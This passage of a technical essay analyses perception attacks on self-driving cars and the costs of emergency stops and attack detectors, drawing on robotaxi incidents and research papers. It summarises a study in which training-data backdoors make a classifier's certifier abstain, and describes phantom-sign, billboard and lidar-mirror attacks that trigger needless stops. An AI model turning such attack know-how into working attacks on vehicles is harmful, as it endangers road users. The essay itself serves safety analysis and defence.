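This design should work well against a patch that hides a car from the camera, because the safety layer does not use the camera and works the same way whatever caused Apollo's error. But Bansal and colleagues exclude lidar spoofing from their guarantee. They also assume that every laser beam that hits a solid object within range returns a usable signal, which may not hold for extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent objects. Fog also breaks this assumption. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the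 lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth.

The safety layer is much less useful for the altered stop sign. It cannot read signs, so it would not brake for the junction. It might brake for a car crossing in front, but the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that the design checks only whether obstacles exist and can respond only with a full stop. The safety layer also cannot cancel braking that Apollo has commanded, so it does not help when an attacker makes the camera detect an obstacle that isn't there.

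The separation between the two systems is essential. According to Zhou and colleagues, emergency braking typically lacks this separation because it relies on the same estimate of the distance to the car in front as the cruise control does. An attacker who corrupts that estimate can defeat both.

### Planning the stop in advance

A vehicle can also plan its stop before it needs one. Each time the planner chooses the next stretch of its normal path, it also calculates a second path, called a fail-safe trajectory, that ends in a safe stop. It commits to the normal path only if the car could still switch to the fail-safe trajectory. After an alarm, the car follows the stored fail-safe trajectory instead of planning a new path from suspect data.

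The stored path depends on the perception used to calculate it. If an attacker suddenly blinds the camera with a laser, a path from just before the attack can still be safe. A sticker on a sign, however, may have been in view from the start, so every stored path may be based on a misread sign. Such a path could avoid all the other vehicles and still end in the middle of the junction.

Detection latency also determines how old the stored path must be. If a detector takes 0.8 seconds to raise an alarm, the car should use a path calculated at least 0.8 seconds earlier, before the attack began. This works only if that path and the normal one are the same for the first 0.8 seconds, or 11 metres at 50 km/h. The path must also remain safe while other road users move. For a stop from 130 km/h, it has to allow for nine seconds of their possible movements, so the car must keep much larger margins than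 in town.

### Remote assistance

A remote operator can help most with attacks that would not fool a person. Someone looking at a video image of the stop sign, for example, will probably recognise it despite the sticker. But the operator could rarely understand the scene and reply within the 1.9 seconds available at 50 km/h. Remote assistance is therefore mainly useful once the vehicle has stopped, and the vehicle must be able to reach a safe place without it.

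Kröger and Brettin note that the operator relies mainly on the vehicle for data about its surroundings. If an attacker has blinded the cameras, the operator may see no more than the car does. False lidar signals are less of a problem if the video still works, because the operator can check whether the reported obstacle is there. In either case the radio link has to be stable, secure and fast enough.

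National rules give operators different powers. In Germany, according to Kröger and Brettin, the operator checks manoeuvres that the driving system proposes and can suggest an alternative if the vehicle requests one. In Switzerland, if the system cannot move the vehicle, only a driver on site may do so. The EU regulation lets an operator request a short move at up to 6 km/h. At that speed the car can stop in about 35 centimetres, so it needs reliable perception only of its immediate surroundings.

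Moving a stopped vehicle has risks of its own. For example, Kröger and Brettin write that a lost connection could leave the vehicle in a worse place, a faulty vehicle could swerve into the next lane, and other drivers might not expect a stationary car to move. They consider operator errors likely, at least at first, because operators may suddenly have to make a difficult decision after a long period with little to do. An operator who has to help several vehicles at once would have even less time for each.

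### Driving on past the manipulated sign

ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a stopped vehicle resumes driving, according to Kröger and Brettin, whereas the EU regulation also accepts the vehicle's self-checks that the cause of the stop has gone. On a literal reading of the EU rule, the cause remains until someone removes the sticker, so the car might have to wait at the sign or have a person drive it away. A more practical reading is that the cause was uncertainty about the sign, which ends once an operator has identified the sign.

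Under the practical interpretation, the operator confirms that the sign is a stop sign, and the car then stores that answer and passes the junction under the normal rules. The car should suppress the alarm only for that sign. If it switched off the whole detector, an attacker could use one obvious sticker to disable it before a second, more dangerous attack.

Confirming a sign is not enough if the attacker is deceiving the lidar or the positioning system, because the vehicle needs continuous measurements from them. The vehicle should stay where it is until its sensors have agreed with one another for some time, unless its position is dangerous enough to justify a short move or a person can drive it. An attacker with a portable transmitter could still follow the car and resume the attack.

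The next driverless car will meet the same altered sign, so a fleet operator could send the sign's location and confirmed meaning to its other vehicles. They could then obey the stop sign without each needing help. The operator would have to delete this information when the highway authority replaced the sign, or the cars might keep stopping there after they no longer had to.

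## What do unnecessary stops cost?

A car that stops without good reason may be hit from behind while it brakes, be hit later while it stands in the lane, or block other people, including ambulance and fire crews. Robotaxis and driver-assistance systems have had incidents of each kind. None of the published accounts attributes an incident to a false attack alarm, so the incidents show the harm a stop can do but not how often an attack detector would cause an unnecessary stop.

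### Abrupt braking

In December 2022 the US regulator NHTSA began investigating Cruise's robotaxis for braking too hard and getting stuck. NHTSA wrote in its opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2022), that both problems turned the cars into unexpected obstacles. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), lists 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes to which the cars contributed. Four of the crashes injured vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

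There was about one crash per 760 hard-braking events and one injury crash per 1,900. But NHTSA selected the events by thresholds such as deceleration, without judging whether the car had needed to brake. If only a tenth of the events were unnecessary and those caused all ten crashes, one unnecessary braking in 76 would have ended in a crash. A fallback that brakes at the EU's target of 4 metres per second squared should be safer than most hard braking. The summary also gives no mileage, so readers cannot calculate how often the cars braked hard per hour of driving.

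False braking may be more likely when another vehicle is close behind, which is also when it is most dangerous. When Cruise recalled its software in August 2024, it gave three causes of unexpected braking. The cars could mispredict the path of someone following closely, lose sensor precision because of a close follower, or react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem and recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 after NHTSA investigated two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025). In the recall filing, Zoox described a motorcyclist who came up quickly behind one of its cars and moved across the lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked harder than necessary, which NHTSA said makes a rear-end collision more likely. An attack detector that compares sensors could have the same weakness if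 a vehicle close behind blocks one sensor's view.

Tesla's "phantom braking" appears to have done much less harm. NHTSA investigated 695,000 cars whose adaptive cruise control could slow them suddenly on an empty road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case in June 2026, lists no collisions and about 25,900 cars with at least one report. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, which could mean anything from gentle braking at 1.5 metres per second squared to emergency braking at 9. Many described sunny roads with shadows across them. Tesla's data also partly matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

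The Tesla result suggests that a brief slowdown does little harm, at least with a driver in the car. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a complete stop. A driverless car has nobody to override the braking. The reports also came from complaints and company data rather than a random sample, and NHTSA noted that complaints rose around news coverage. The agency closed the case because it saw little hazard to drivers, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

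False emergency braking is a separate problem. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars with early access to a test version of its driving software (Fox Business, *Tesla 'software communication error' prompts recall of nearly 12,000 US vehicles*). According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, a software inconsistency could make the system calculate negative speeds for nearby objects, triggering false collision warnings and emergency braking. A faulty update to an attack detector could likewise cause the same false alarm in thousands of cars at once.

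### Standing in a live lane

NHTSA also reviewed cases in which Cruise cars had become stuck and found no crashes or injuries. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. The closing summary does not give the number of cases, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate. Cruise also ran its taxis in cities, and a stationary car is easier to avoid on a 25 mph street than on a motorway.

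A much larger stoppage occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, and police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", as reported in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Investigators had not established the cause by the next day.

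Some of the cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but GDN Online reported that some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Police said nobody was hurt, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of rear-end collisions and passengers who waited for hours.

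The danger grows with the time a car spends in the lane, because every approaching driver has to notice it. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop. If *q* vehicles per hour approach in that lane, the car stands there for *t* hours, and each driver has a small probability *p* of hitting it, the expected number of collisions is

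*q·t·p*

Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use a lane and one driver in 100,000 would hit a car stopped in it (both figures are invented). A one-minute stop exposes 20 drivers and causes an expected 0.0002 collisions. A two-hour stop exposes 2,400 drivers and causes an expected 0.024 collisions, 120 times as many. In practice, a queue may form and protect the stopped car, but the driver at the back is then at risk. A vehicle that can clear a false alarm within seconds therefore does much less expected harm than one that has to wait for help.

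### Blocking traffic and waiting for help

That wait can become long when many cars need help at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, about a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's robotaxis stalled and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service until Sunday, according to Mission Local (2025). *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reported that at least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles.

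The cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. The centre's commentary also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free the cars in a particular order.

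Waymo considered the power cut the main cause of the gridlock, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Losing those networks would make it harder for cars to reach remote staff. An earthquake or fire could also knock out both power and mobile networks, when ambulances most need clear roads.

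Remote assistance can quickly be overwhelmed. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 500 cars and 20 remote operators, and each request takes an operator one minute. If every car asks for help once an hour, about eight operators are busy at any time. If each car starts asking six times per hour of driving, the operators can answer only 1,200 requests an hour, enough to keep 200 cars moving. The other 300 are stopped at any given time, and each request keeps a car stopped for about 15 minutes.

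Waymo's cars stopped because they were unsure about a real change in the city, not because a detector suspected an attack. But an attack detector that asks for human confirmation would put the same kind of load on operators, since low sun or a new roadside advertisement design could trigger alarms in many cars at once. Waymo said afterwards that it would improve how its software handles power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Sharing each operator's answer with the whole fleet would be a comparable improvement for an attack detector.

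### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

A stopped car can pull over to avoid blocking the lane, but this means moving again, possibly with perception that has already failed. A Cruise robotaxi did this in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the event from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

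A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road against a pedestrian signal and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It was right to brake, but a twentieth of a second after stopping it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car moved because its software had misidentified the collision. After a crash, Cruise's cars either pulled over or stayed where they were, depending on the type of collision. Cruise's recall filing, the *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), explains that the software classified the impact as a side collision and so chose to pull over. In fact, the front bumper had hit the woman, and she was under the car.

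The car's own body had largely hidden her from its lidar at the moment of impact. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected the legs and neither classified nor tracked them. Her body then held the car back so much that a wheel spun. The car registered the spin as a problem with its own movement and slowed to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without this reaction, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

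Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but it acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. It also concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman is more critical, pointing out that 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its own predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. Exponent's data also showed that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

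Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision and not move until it knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over. If the car had waited, they might have stopped it from moving. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stalled robotaxis encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. But a rule that every car must wait can cause gridlock when hundreds request help at once, as in San Francisco two years later.

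Cruise recalled the software on all 950 affected systems and changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay put. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles when the accident happened. If the rate were one in 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance would be about 39%, but at one in 100 million it would be about 5%. A single accident is weak evidence, but it makes the optimistic end of Cruise's range harder to believe.

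The event shows that a car can stop correctly and then do further harm by trying to reach a safer place, although it involved neither a false alarm nor an attacker. A car that pulls over after an attack alarm takes a similar risk if the attack has corrupted the sensors that cover its sides. If the alarm is false, those sensors are probably working, so pulling over should usually be safer.

### What the crash data leave out

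Published data do not directly show how often stopped automated cars get hit. US companies must report many crashes to NHTSA, which expects about 5,425 reports a year on vehicles with automated driving systems (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). But NHTSA does not collect total mileage, because it uses the reports to look for defects rather than to compare fleets. Without mileage, a rise in rear-end collisions could be due to bad braking or just more driving.

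The rules also leave out many of the minor crashes most relevant to false stops. If another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage, the company usually does not have to report it. NHTSA designed this limit to filter out such incidents. More serious crashes must still be reported, including collisions between other vehicles to which the robotaxi's braking contributed. Near misses and unnecessary stops that do not lead to a crash are missing from the data.

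Reports also depend on what companies disclose. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met state and federal regulators the next day. In those first meetings, Cruise staff tried to show a full video but did not mention the dragging. The lawyers found no proof that the staff had meant to mislead anyone. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, the part of the accident in which the fallback itself did harm.

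The new UN rules may not fill the gap if authorities accept SAE's narrow reading of the reporting duty in the GlobalAutoRegs summary, because that reading exempts stops in unsafe places. The manoeuvre records that the EU requires are more useful. An authority could combine them with hours driven and crash reports to calculate stops per hour driven and the share of stops that end in a collision.

### When is detection worth its false stops?

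A detector reduces total harm if the attacks it catches would have done more damage than the stops it causes. Let *a* be the number of attacks per million hours of driving, *d* the share that the detector catches in time, and *f* the number of false stops per million hours. Let *Ha* be the average harm from an undetected attack and *Hs* the average harm from a stop. Without a detector, the expected harm per million hours is *a·Ha*. With one, it is

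*a·d·Hs + a·(1 − d)·Ha + f·Hs*

The terms represent stops during detected attacks, undetected attacks and false stops. The detector reduces harm when this sum is less than *a·Ha*, which simplifies to

*a·d·(Ha − Hs) > f·Hs*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10 attacks per million hours, the detector catches 95% of them, and an undetected attack does 50 times as much harm as a stop. The left side is then 10 × 0.95 × 49 *Hs*, or 465.5 *Hs*, so the detector helps only if there are fewer than about 466 false stops per million hours, or roughly one every 2,150 hours.

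At 1,000 false stops per million hours, the detector would catch 9.5 of the 10 attacks, but fewer than 1% of its alarms would be responses to attacks. Total harm would be about 1,035 *Hs*, compared with 500 *Hs* without a detector. At 100 false stops per million hours, total harm would fall to about 135 *Hs*, even though more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

False alarms outnumber real ones here because attacks are so rare, which statisticians call a base-rate effect. But a detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. The same condition can be written as

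*a·d / (a·d + f) > Hs / Ha*

The left side is the share of alarms that are real. If an undetected attack is 50 times as harmful as a stop, more than 2% of alarms must be real for the detector to help.

The limit depends much more on some assumptions than on others.

| Assumption changed from the example | Highest useful rate of false stops per million hours |
|---|---|
| None | 466 |
| Detector catches 50% of attacks instead of 95% | 245 |
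| Detector catches 99% | 485 |
| One attack per million hours instead of 10 | 47 |
| Undetected attack 5 times as harmful as a stop, instead of 50 | 38 |
| Undetected attack 500 times as harmful | About 4,740 |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% barely changes the limit, but the frequency of attacks and the ratio of the two harms can each change it tenfold. Once a detector catches most attacks, its designers would usually do better to reduce false stops or make them safer.

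Published detectors seem far from meeting the limit in the example. PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's motion fits its label, wrongly flagged 5% of clean tracks. If a car tracks 100 objects an hour, a low guess for city driving, that is five false alarms an hour, or five million per million hours. If every alarm caused a stop, the rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 10,000.

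A graded response could close some of this gap. Suppose a slowdown does a hundredth as much harm as a stop, and 95% of false alarms clear while the car slows down. Each false alarm then does 0.06 *Hs* of harm on average, and the limit rises from 466 false stops to about 7,800 false alarms per million hours. The Tesla investigation offers some support for assuming that a slowdown does little harm, but only with a driver ready to override it. The detector also has to catch attacks early enough for the car to slow down first and then stop.

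### Which quantities are unknown?

The number of attacks is the hardest to estimate. Most evidence of perception attacks comes from researchers who staged them, and silent failures are hard to count. The number could also change once cars have detectors, because some attackers might give up and others might learn to trigger alarms to block a road. Those added stops would be neither false alarms nor prevented crashes.

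The harm from an undetected attack is also uncertain. A car that misses a stop sign may cross an empty junction safely or hit a cyclist. If a stop carried the same risk as one of Cruise's hard-braking events, about one in 1,900 stops would injure someone. Under the assumed ratio of 50, about one in 38 undetected attacks would then have to injure someone. That rate is plausible for a hidden stop sign at a busy junction but probably too high for a speed limit changed from 30 to 40.

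The harm from a stop varies widely between roads, which an average doesn't show. Stopping in a motorway lane might do five times as much harm as stopping on a quiet street. With the other numbers unchanged, an undetected attack would then be only 10 times as harmful as a stop, and the limit would fall from 466 to about 86. A manufacturer could require stronger evidence before the car stops on a motorway, but the car would then miss more attacks there. A stop during a real attack may also be more dangerous than a false stop, because the car has lost some of its perception. If it did 10 times as much harm, the limit in the original example would fall only to 380, because real attacks are rare.

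The formula assumes that harms add up, which is wrong when stops happen together. One stationary robotaxi delays the cars behind it, but a hundred can block several routes and overwhelm the staff who are meant to free them. Two fleets with the same annual number of false stops could therefore cause very different amounts of harm. An authority would need to know both the total number of stops and how many cars stopped at the same time.

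Breaking even is also a low standard. At 466 false stops per million hours, a fleet of 500 cars that each drive 15 hours a day would make three or four false stops a day, compared with one attack about every 13 days. By the break-even calculation, this is no worse than having no detector, but the drivers who run into the stopped cars might not be the people the detector protects.

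## Can attackers trigger the stops on purpose?

Attackers can trigger stops on purpose, and a correct-or-alarm requirement would count many of these stops as successes. If someone puts a sticker on a sign to make the car stop, a car that raises an alarm and stops meets the requirement while doing what the attacker wanted. A limit on false alarms would not catch this, because the alarm is a response to a real attack. The attack can work even if the car reads the stop sign correctly, because the car may still flag the sticker as suspicious, stop and wait for help.

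The detection rate is therefore also the success rate of an attacker who wants the car to stop. To hide a sign from a car with VisionGuard* and its ten-frame vote, an attacker needs a sticker that evades the detector throughout the approach, but a crude sticker that triggers the detector for half a second is enough to stop the car.

### Forcing a classifier to abstain

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, attacked a fallback of this kind in the laboratory. They targeted an image classifier paired with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to the image would alter the label. If the proof succeeds, the system uses the label. Otherwise it abstains and switches to a fallback, which in a self-driving car could mean asking a driver to take over.

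The attacker plants a backdoor during training, so that the classifier behaves normally until a particular mark, the trigger, appears in an image. The trigger then makes the certifier's proof fail, whereas most backdoors make the classifier give the wrong label. Lorenz and colleagues tested an attacker who controls the training, as a dishonest supplier might, and a weaker one who can only add images equal to 1% of the original training set.

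The table shows how often the system abstained. The second column gives the largest change to each pixel that the proof had to cover, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images and attacker | Pixel change covered | Abstains on clean images | Abstains when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, attacker adds data | 0.02 | 2.8% | 66.2% |
| Digits, attacker controls training | 0.05 | 5.9% | 100% |
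| Road signs, attacker adds data | 0.005 | 17.8% | 59.2% |
| Road signs, larger network, attacker adds data | 0.005 | 80% | 90% |

In the second test, the classifier still labelled 98.6% of the marked digits correctly, but the system abstained on all of them. The share of certified images was 95 percentage points lower than with a classifier that had no backdoor, which is the paper's headline figure. The abstract links that figure to 1% poisoned data, but the attacker in this test controlled the training. When the attacker could only add data, the largest drops were 77 points in the main results and about 85 in a separate test.

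Lorenz and colleagues express the average cost of a decision as

*c = c(model) + a·c(fallback)*

where *a* is the share of cases in which the system abstains. In the first road-sign test, the trigger more than tripled *a*, and so tripled the load on the fallback. If the fallback is a person, each case takes roughly a thousand times as long as it takes the model. A company that staffs its remote centre for the abstentions it measures on clean images would therefore have far too few people during an attack.

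Three existing defences against backdoors did little. Two failed to detect the backdoor because they are designed to detect triggers that cause one particular wrong label. The third, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, raised the certified share of marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean digits.

These results show that someone can attack the fallback itself, but they overstate the danger from a passer-by, who has no access to a carmaker's training data. The triggers were also digital marks in the corner of an image rather than printed stickers on a street. The last row of the table shows that, on the larger network, the certifier abstained on four in five clean signs even without an attack, so a car relying on it could not operate. However, a passer-by would not need a backdoor to trigger the kind of detector described earlier, because such detectors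 are built to react to ordinary adversarial stickers.

### Harmless objects beside the road

A car with perfect perception and no attack detector can also stop needlessly. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents PlanFuzz, a testing tool that searches for harmless objects that make a planner give up a manoeuvre it should complete. The objects must be off the road or obeying traffic rules, like a parked bicycle or a car in another lane. PlanFuzz gives the planner the true position and size of every object, then changes the arrangement step by step, guided by how close the planner's code came to a decision to stop.

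Wan and colleagues tested three planners, two from different versions of Apollo and one from Autoware, another open-source driving system. PlanFuzz found flaws of this kind in all three, nine in total. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could prevent it from changing lanes, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one simulation, Autoware stopped about ten metres before some cardboard boxes that were outside its lane and was still there half an hour later. In another, Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because of parked bicycles, even though it had timeouts meant to end such waits.

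The team also drove a real car past a box and a bin in a car park and fed the recorded lidar data to Autoware, which returned a stop decision in every frame. A person was driving for safety reasons, so the test did not show whether the car would actually have stopped.

Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. The others came from deliberate caution. For example, a fixed safety margin around every object can make a clear lane seem too narrow. Smaller margins would remove this flaw but might cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows down, but did not test this. The planners they studied are several years old, and the commercial robotaxi companies do not publish theirs, so the findings may not apply to today's fleets.

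Neither version of the safety requirement addresses these stops. Perception is correct and nothing has been manipulated in a way that a detector should flag, so the vehicle meets both versions even though it has stopped.

### Phantom objects

Other attackers make the car perceive an obstacle or sign that isn't there. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a preprint by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, describes phantoms, images without depth that a driver-assistance system treats as real objects. The phantoms made cars brake, steer into the oncoming lane and report fake road signs. In a later paper with the same main title, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues report that Tesla's Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road because a stop sign appeared for 0.125 seconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarising an article in Wired, gives 0.42 seconds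 for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for a Mobileye system. A driver could easily miss a sign shown for either length of time.

In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) simulated pictures on the road surface that look like solid objects from the height of a car's camera. In good conditions, four object detectors misread the pictures, and three did so in every frame from seven to nine metres away. A car at 30 mph covers eight metres in about 0.6 seconds, so Shuvo and Hossain warn of hard braking and rear-end collisions. But their success rate counts misread frames, not stops. A car that braked at 8 metres per second squared over those eight metres would still be doing about 16 mph when it reached the picture. If it then recognised the road as clear, it would have slowed sharply without stopping, but an attack alarm could bring it to a full stop.

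Attackers can create phantom objects for lidar too. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used roadside mirrors that cost about $60 to reflect a car's own laser pulses, so the lidar detected an object where there was none. A real test vehicle running Autoware made false emergency stops. The mirrors need no power or electronics, and the returning pulses are genuine, so checks for forged laser signals don't detect the attack.

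In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in simulation to test a defence. Without the defence, Autoware stopped in all 20 drives past the mirror. Each stop lasted less than two seconds, but when the researchers added a following car whose driver took 1.75 seconds to react, it hit the stopped car in all five runs. These collisions would probably have been minor, because the Autoware car was making a turn in which it slowed to about 7 km/h even without the attack. They still show that a very brief stop can do harm.

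A phantom can stop a car in front of a following driver whether or not the car meets a correct-or-alarm requirement. The car violates the requirement if it stops for the phantom without an alarm, because perception has failed silently, but it passes if it stops because a detector raised an alarm.

### Why not just stand in front of the car?

Anyone can already stop a driverless car by standing in front of it. Activists in San Francisco did something similar in the summer of 2023, when they put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis, which then stayed still until someone removed the cones. The cars were reacting to a real object, so they had not misperceived anything. The activists wanted publicity for their objections to the robotaxis, so they had no reason to hide what they were doing.

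Remote staff cannot always get a stopped car moving again quickly. Wan and colleagues describe a video, unrelated to the protests, of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes beside cones that did not block its way. Two calls for remote help made things worse, and Waymo had to send a roadside team.

The table compares ordinary obstruction with the other methods. The cost of the mirrors comes from Yahia and colleagues, and the remaining entries are partly judgements based on the published tests.

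| Method | Cost | Place and speed | Is the attacker there? | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the road | None | Slow streets, at the attacker's own risk | Yes | One, plus the traffic behind |
| Cone on the bonnet | One cone | Where a car has already stopped | Briefly | One per cone |
| Objects beside the road | Almost none | Some narrow roads and junctions | No | Each passing car with the same flaw |
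| Mirror beside the road | About $60 | Shown in slow driving | No | Each passing car with a susceptible lidar |
| Sign on a digital billboard | Access to the screen | Any road in view of the screen | No | Each susceptible car in view |
| Sticker that sets off an attack detector | A few dollars | Wherever there is a sign | No | Each passing car with that detector |
| Backdoor in a classifier | Access to training | Wherever the trigger appears | No | Each car that uses the classifier |

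The objection is right about stopping one car on a slow street. Standing in front of the car is easier and more reliable than using a sticker, and a manufacturer gains little by defending against the sticker alone. The objection is weaker on a fast road, because few people will step in front of a car at 80 km/h, whereas a billboard or sticker endangers road users but not the attacker.

Placing objects by the road is also easier to deny than stepping in front of a car. Witnesses and the car's cameras can see a person in the road, but boxes on a verge look like rubbish, and human drivers go past them without noticing anything odd. Intent would be hard to prove even for a printed advertisement. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes advertisements that a Mobileye 630 PRO classified as traffic signs, but it also shows a Tesla mistaking an ordinary Burger King sign for a stop sign.

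The largest difference is how many cars one person can stop. Suppose the hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, each driving 15 hours a day, passes one junction a total of 150 times a day. A sticker there that sets off the detector every time and stays up for three days would cause 450 stops in 22,500 hours of driving. That is 20,000 stops per million hours, about 43 times the break-even limit of 466 in the earlier example. To do the same by standing in the road, a person would have to stay at the junction for three days without being moved on.

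Wan and colleagues suggest that a company might mount such an attack to damage a competitor's reputation, and that others might have political or financial reasons, as with denial-of-service attacks on websites. An attacker could also choose a location where a stop would be especially disruptive, such as a motorway exit or the road outside a fire station. These motives are plausible, but none of the experiments above measures how common they are.

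### Confirming the danger with another sensor

The obvious countermeasure is to brake only if a second sensor confirms the danger. A stop sign on a billboard has no signpost behind it, and a picture on the road has no height, so lidar could reveal that both are phantoms. A camera could likewise show that there is nothing where a mirror has created a lidar phantom.

However, the same rule can help an attacker hide a real obstacle. The table assumes that the sensors are independent and that the attacker can make each one report a false obstacle or miss a real one.

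| The car brakes if an obstacle appears to | Sensors to deceive for a needless stop | Sensors to deceive to hide an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two sensors | 2 | 1 |
| At least two of three sensors | 2 | 2 |

Requiring both sensors to agree before the car stops makes it harder for attackers to cause needless stops, but easier to prevent necessary ones, because fooling one sensor is enough. Yahia and colleagues found that mirrors can also hide objects from lidar, such as a traffic cone marking road damage. A car that needed lidar to confirm what its camera saw would then ignore the cone. A third independent sensor avoids the trade-off, but it adds cost, and some tasks have no suitable third sensor, such as reading signs, which lidar cannot do.

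A detector can instead look for physical evidence that an object is a phantom. *Phantom of the ADAS* describes one that examines an object's context, surface and reflected light. Its AUC is 0.99, which means it would rank a random phantom as more suspicious than a random real object 99% of the time. AUC does not measure how many real signs the detector would dismiss at a given threshold, and the vehicle could fail to stop whenever it dismisses a real stop sign.

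Bouferroum and colleagues measured this side effect for their own defence, MirrorGuard. It looks for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors and removes unusually dark lidar points that seem to lie behind them. A mirror is opaque, so the laser cannot have reached anything behind it. In nine real recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom car's points, and in simulation it prevented all the stops and collisions. After filtering, an object detector still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had found before.

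An attacker could try to make the filter erase a real person by creating a phantom beside them. In the simulations, MirrorGuard then removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's lidar points and 1.2% of a car's, probably too few to make either disappear. But it also holds back suspicious points for up to 0.73 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. If the delayed points belonged to a real object, a car at 30 km/h would travel about five metres further before it could react. MirrorGuard only removes phantoms, so other defences would have to deal with mirrors that hide real objects.

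### Slowing down first and limiting repeated stops

A graded response makes short phantoms much less useful to attackers. If a car starts to slow down at the first sign of trouble but stops fully only when the evidence has lasted half a second, a stop sign that appears for 125 milliseconds slows it very little. The mirror phantoms would still make the car stop fully, because they lasted 2.4 seconds on average in the real recordings.

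If a car waits for lasting evidence before it stops, an attacker can suppress a warranted stop in two ways. The attacker can interfere only in short bursts, so that the evidence never lasts long enough, although a printed sticker cannot do this. The attacker can also exploit the delay. At 30 mph, the car travels 6.7 metres in half a second, which may be all the spare distance it had before a junction.

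Limits on repeated stops are riskier. Suppose a car ignores its attack detector after three alarms in an hour, so that vandals can't hold it up all day. An attacker could then use three conspicuous stickers as decoys before a dangerous one. Any other limit that switches off the detector has the same weakness.

A safer limit takes the car out of service instead. After three alarms, the car could drive slowly to a depot or parking place, with the detector still on, and wait for an inspection. This never suppresses a stop, but it lets an attacker take the car off the road with three stickers. The operator has to choose between losing some of the stops and losing the use of the car, and a safety requirement should allow only the loss of use.

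### Warning the rest of the fleet

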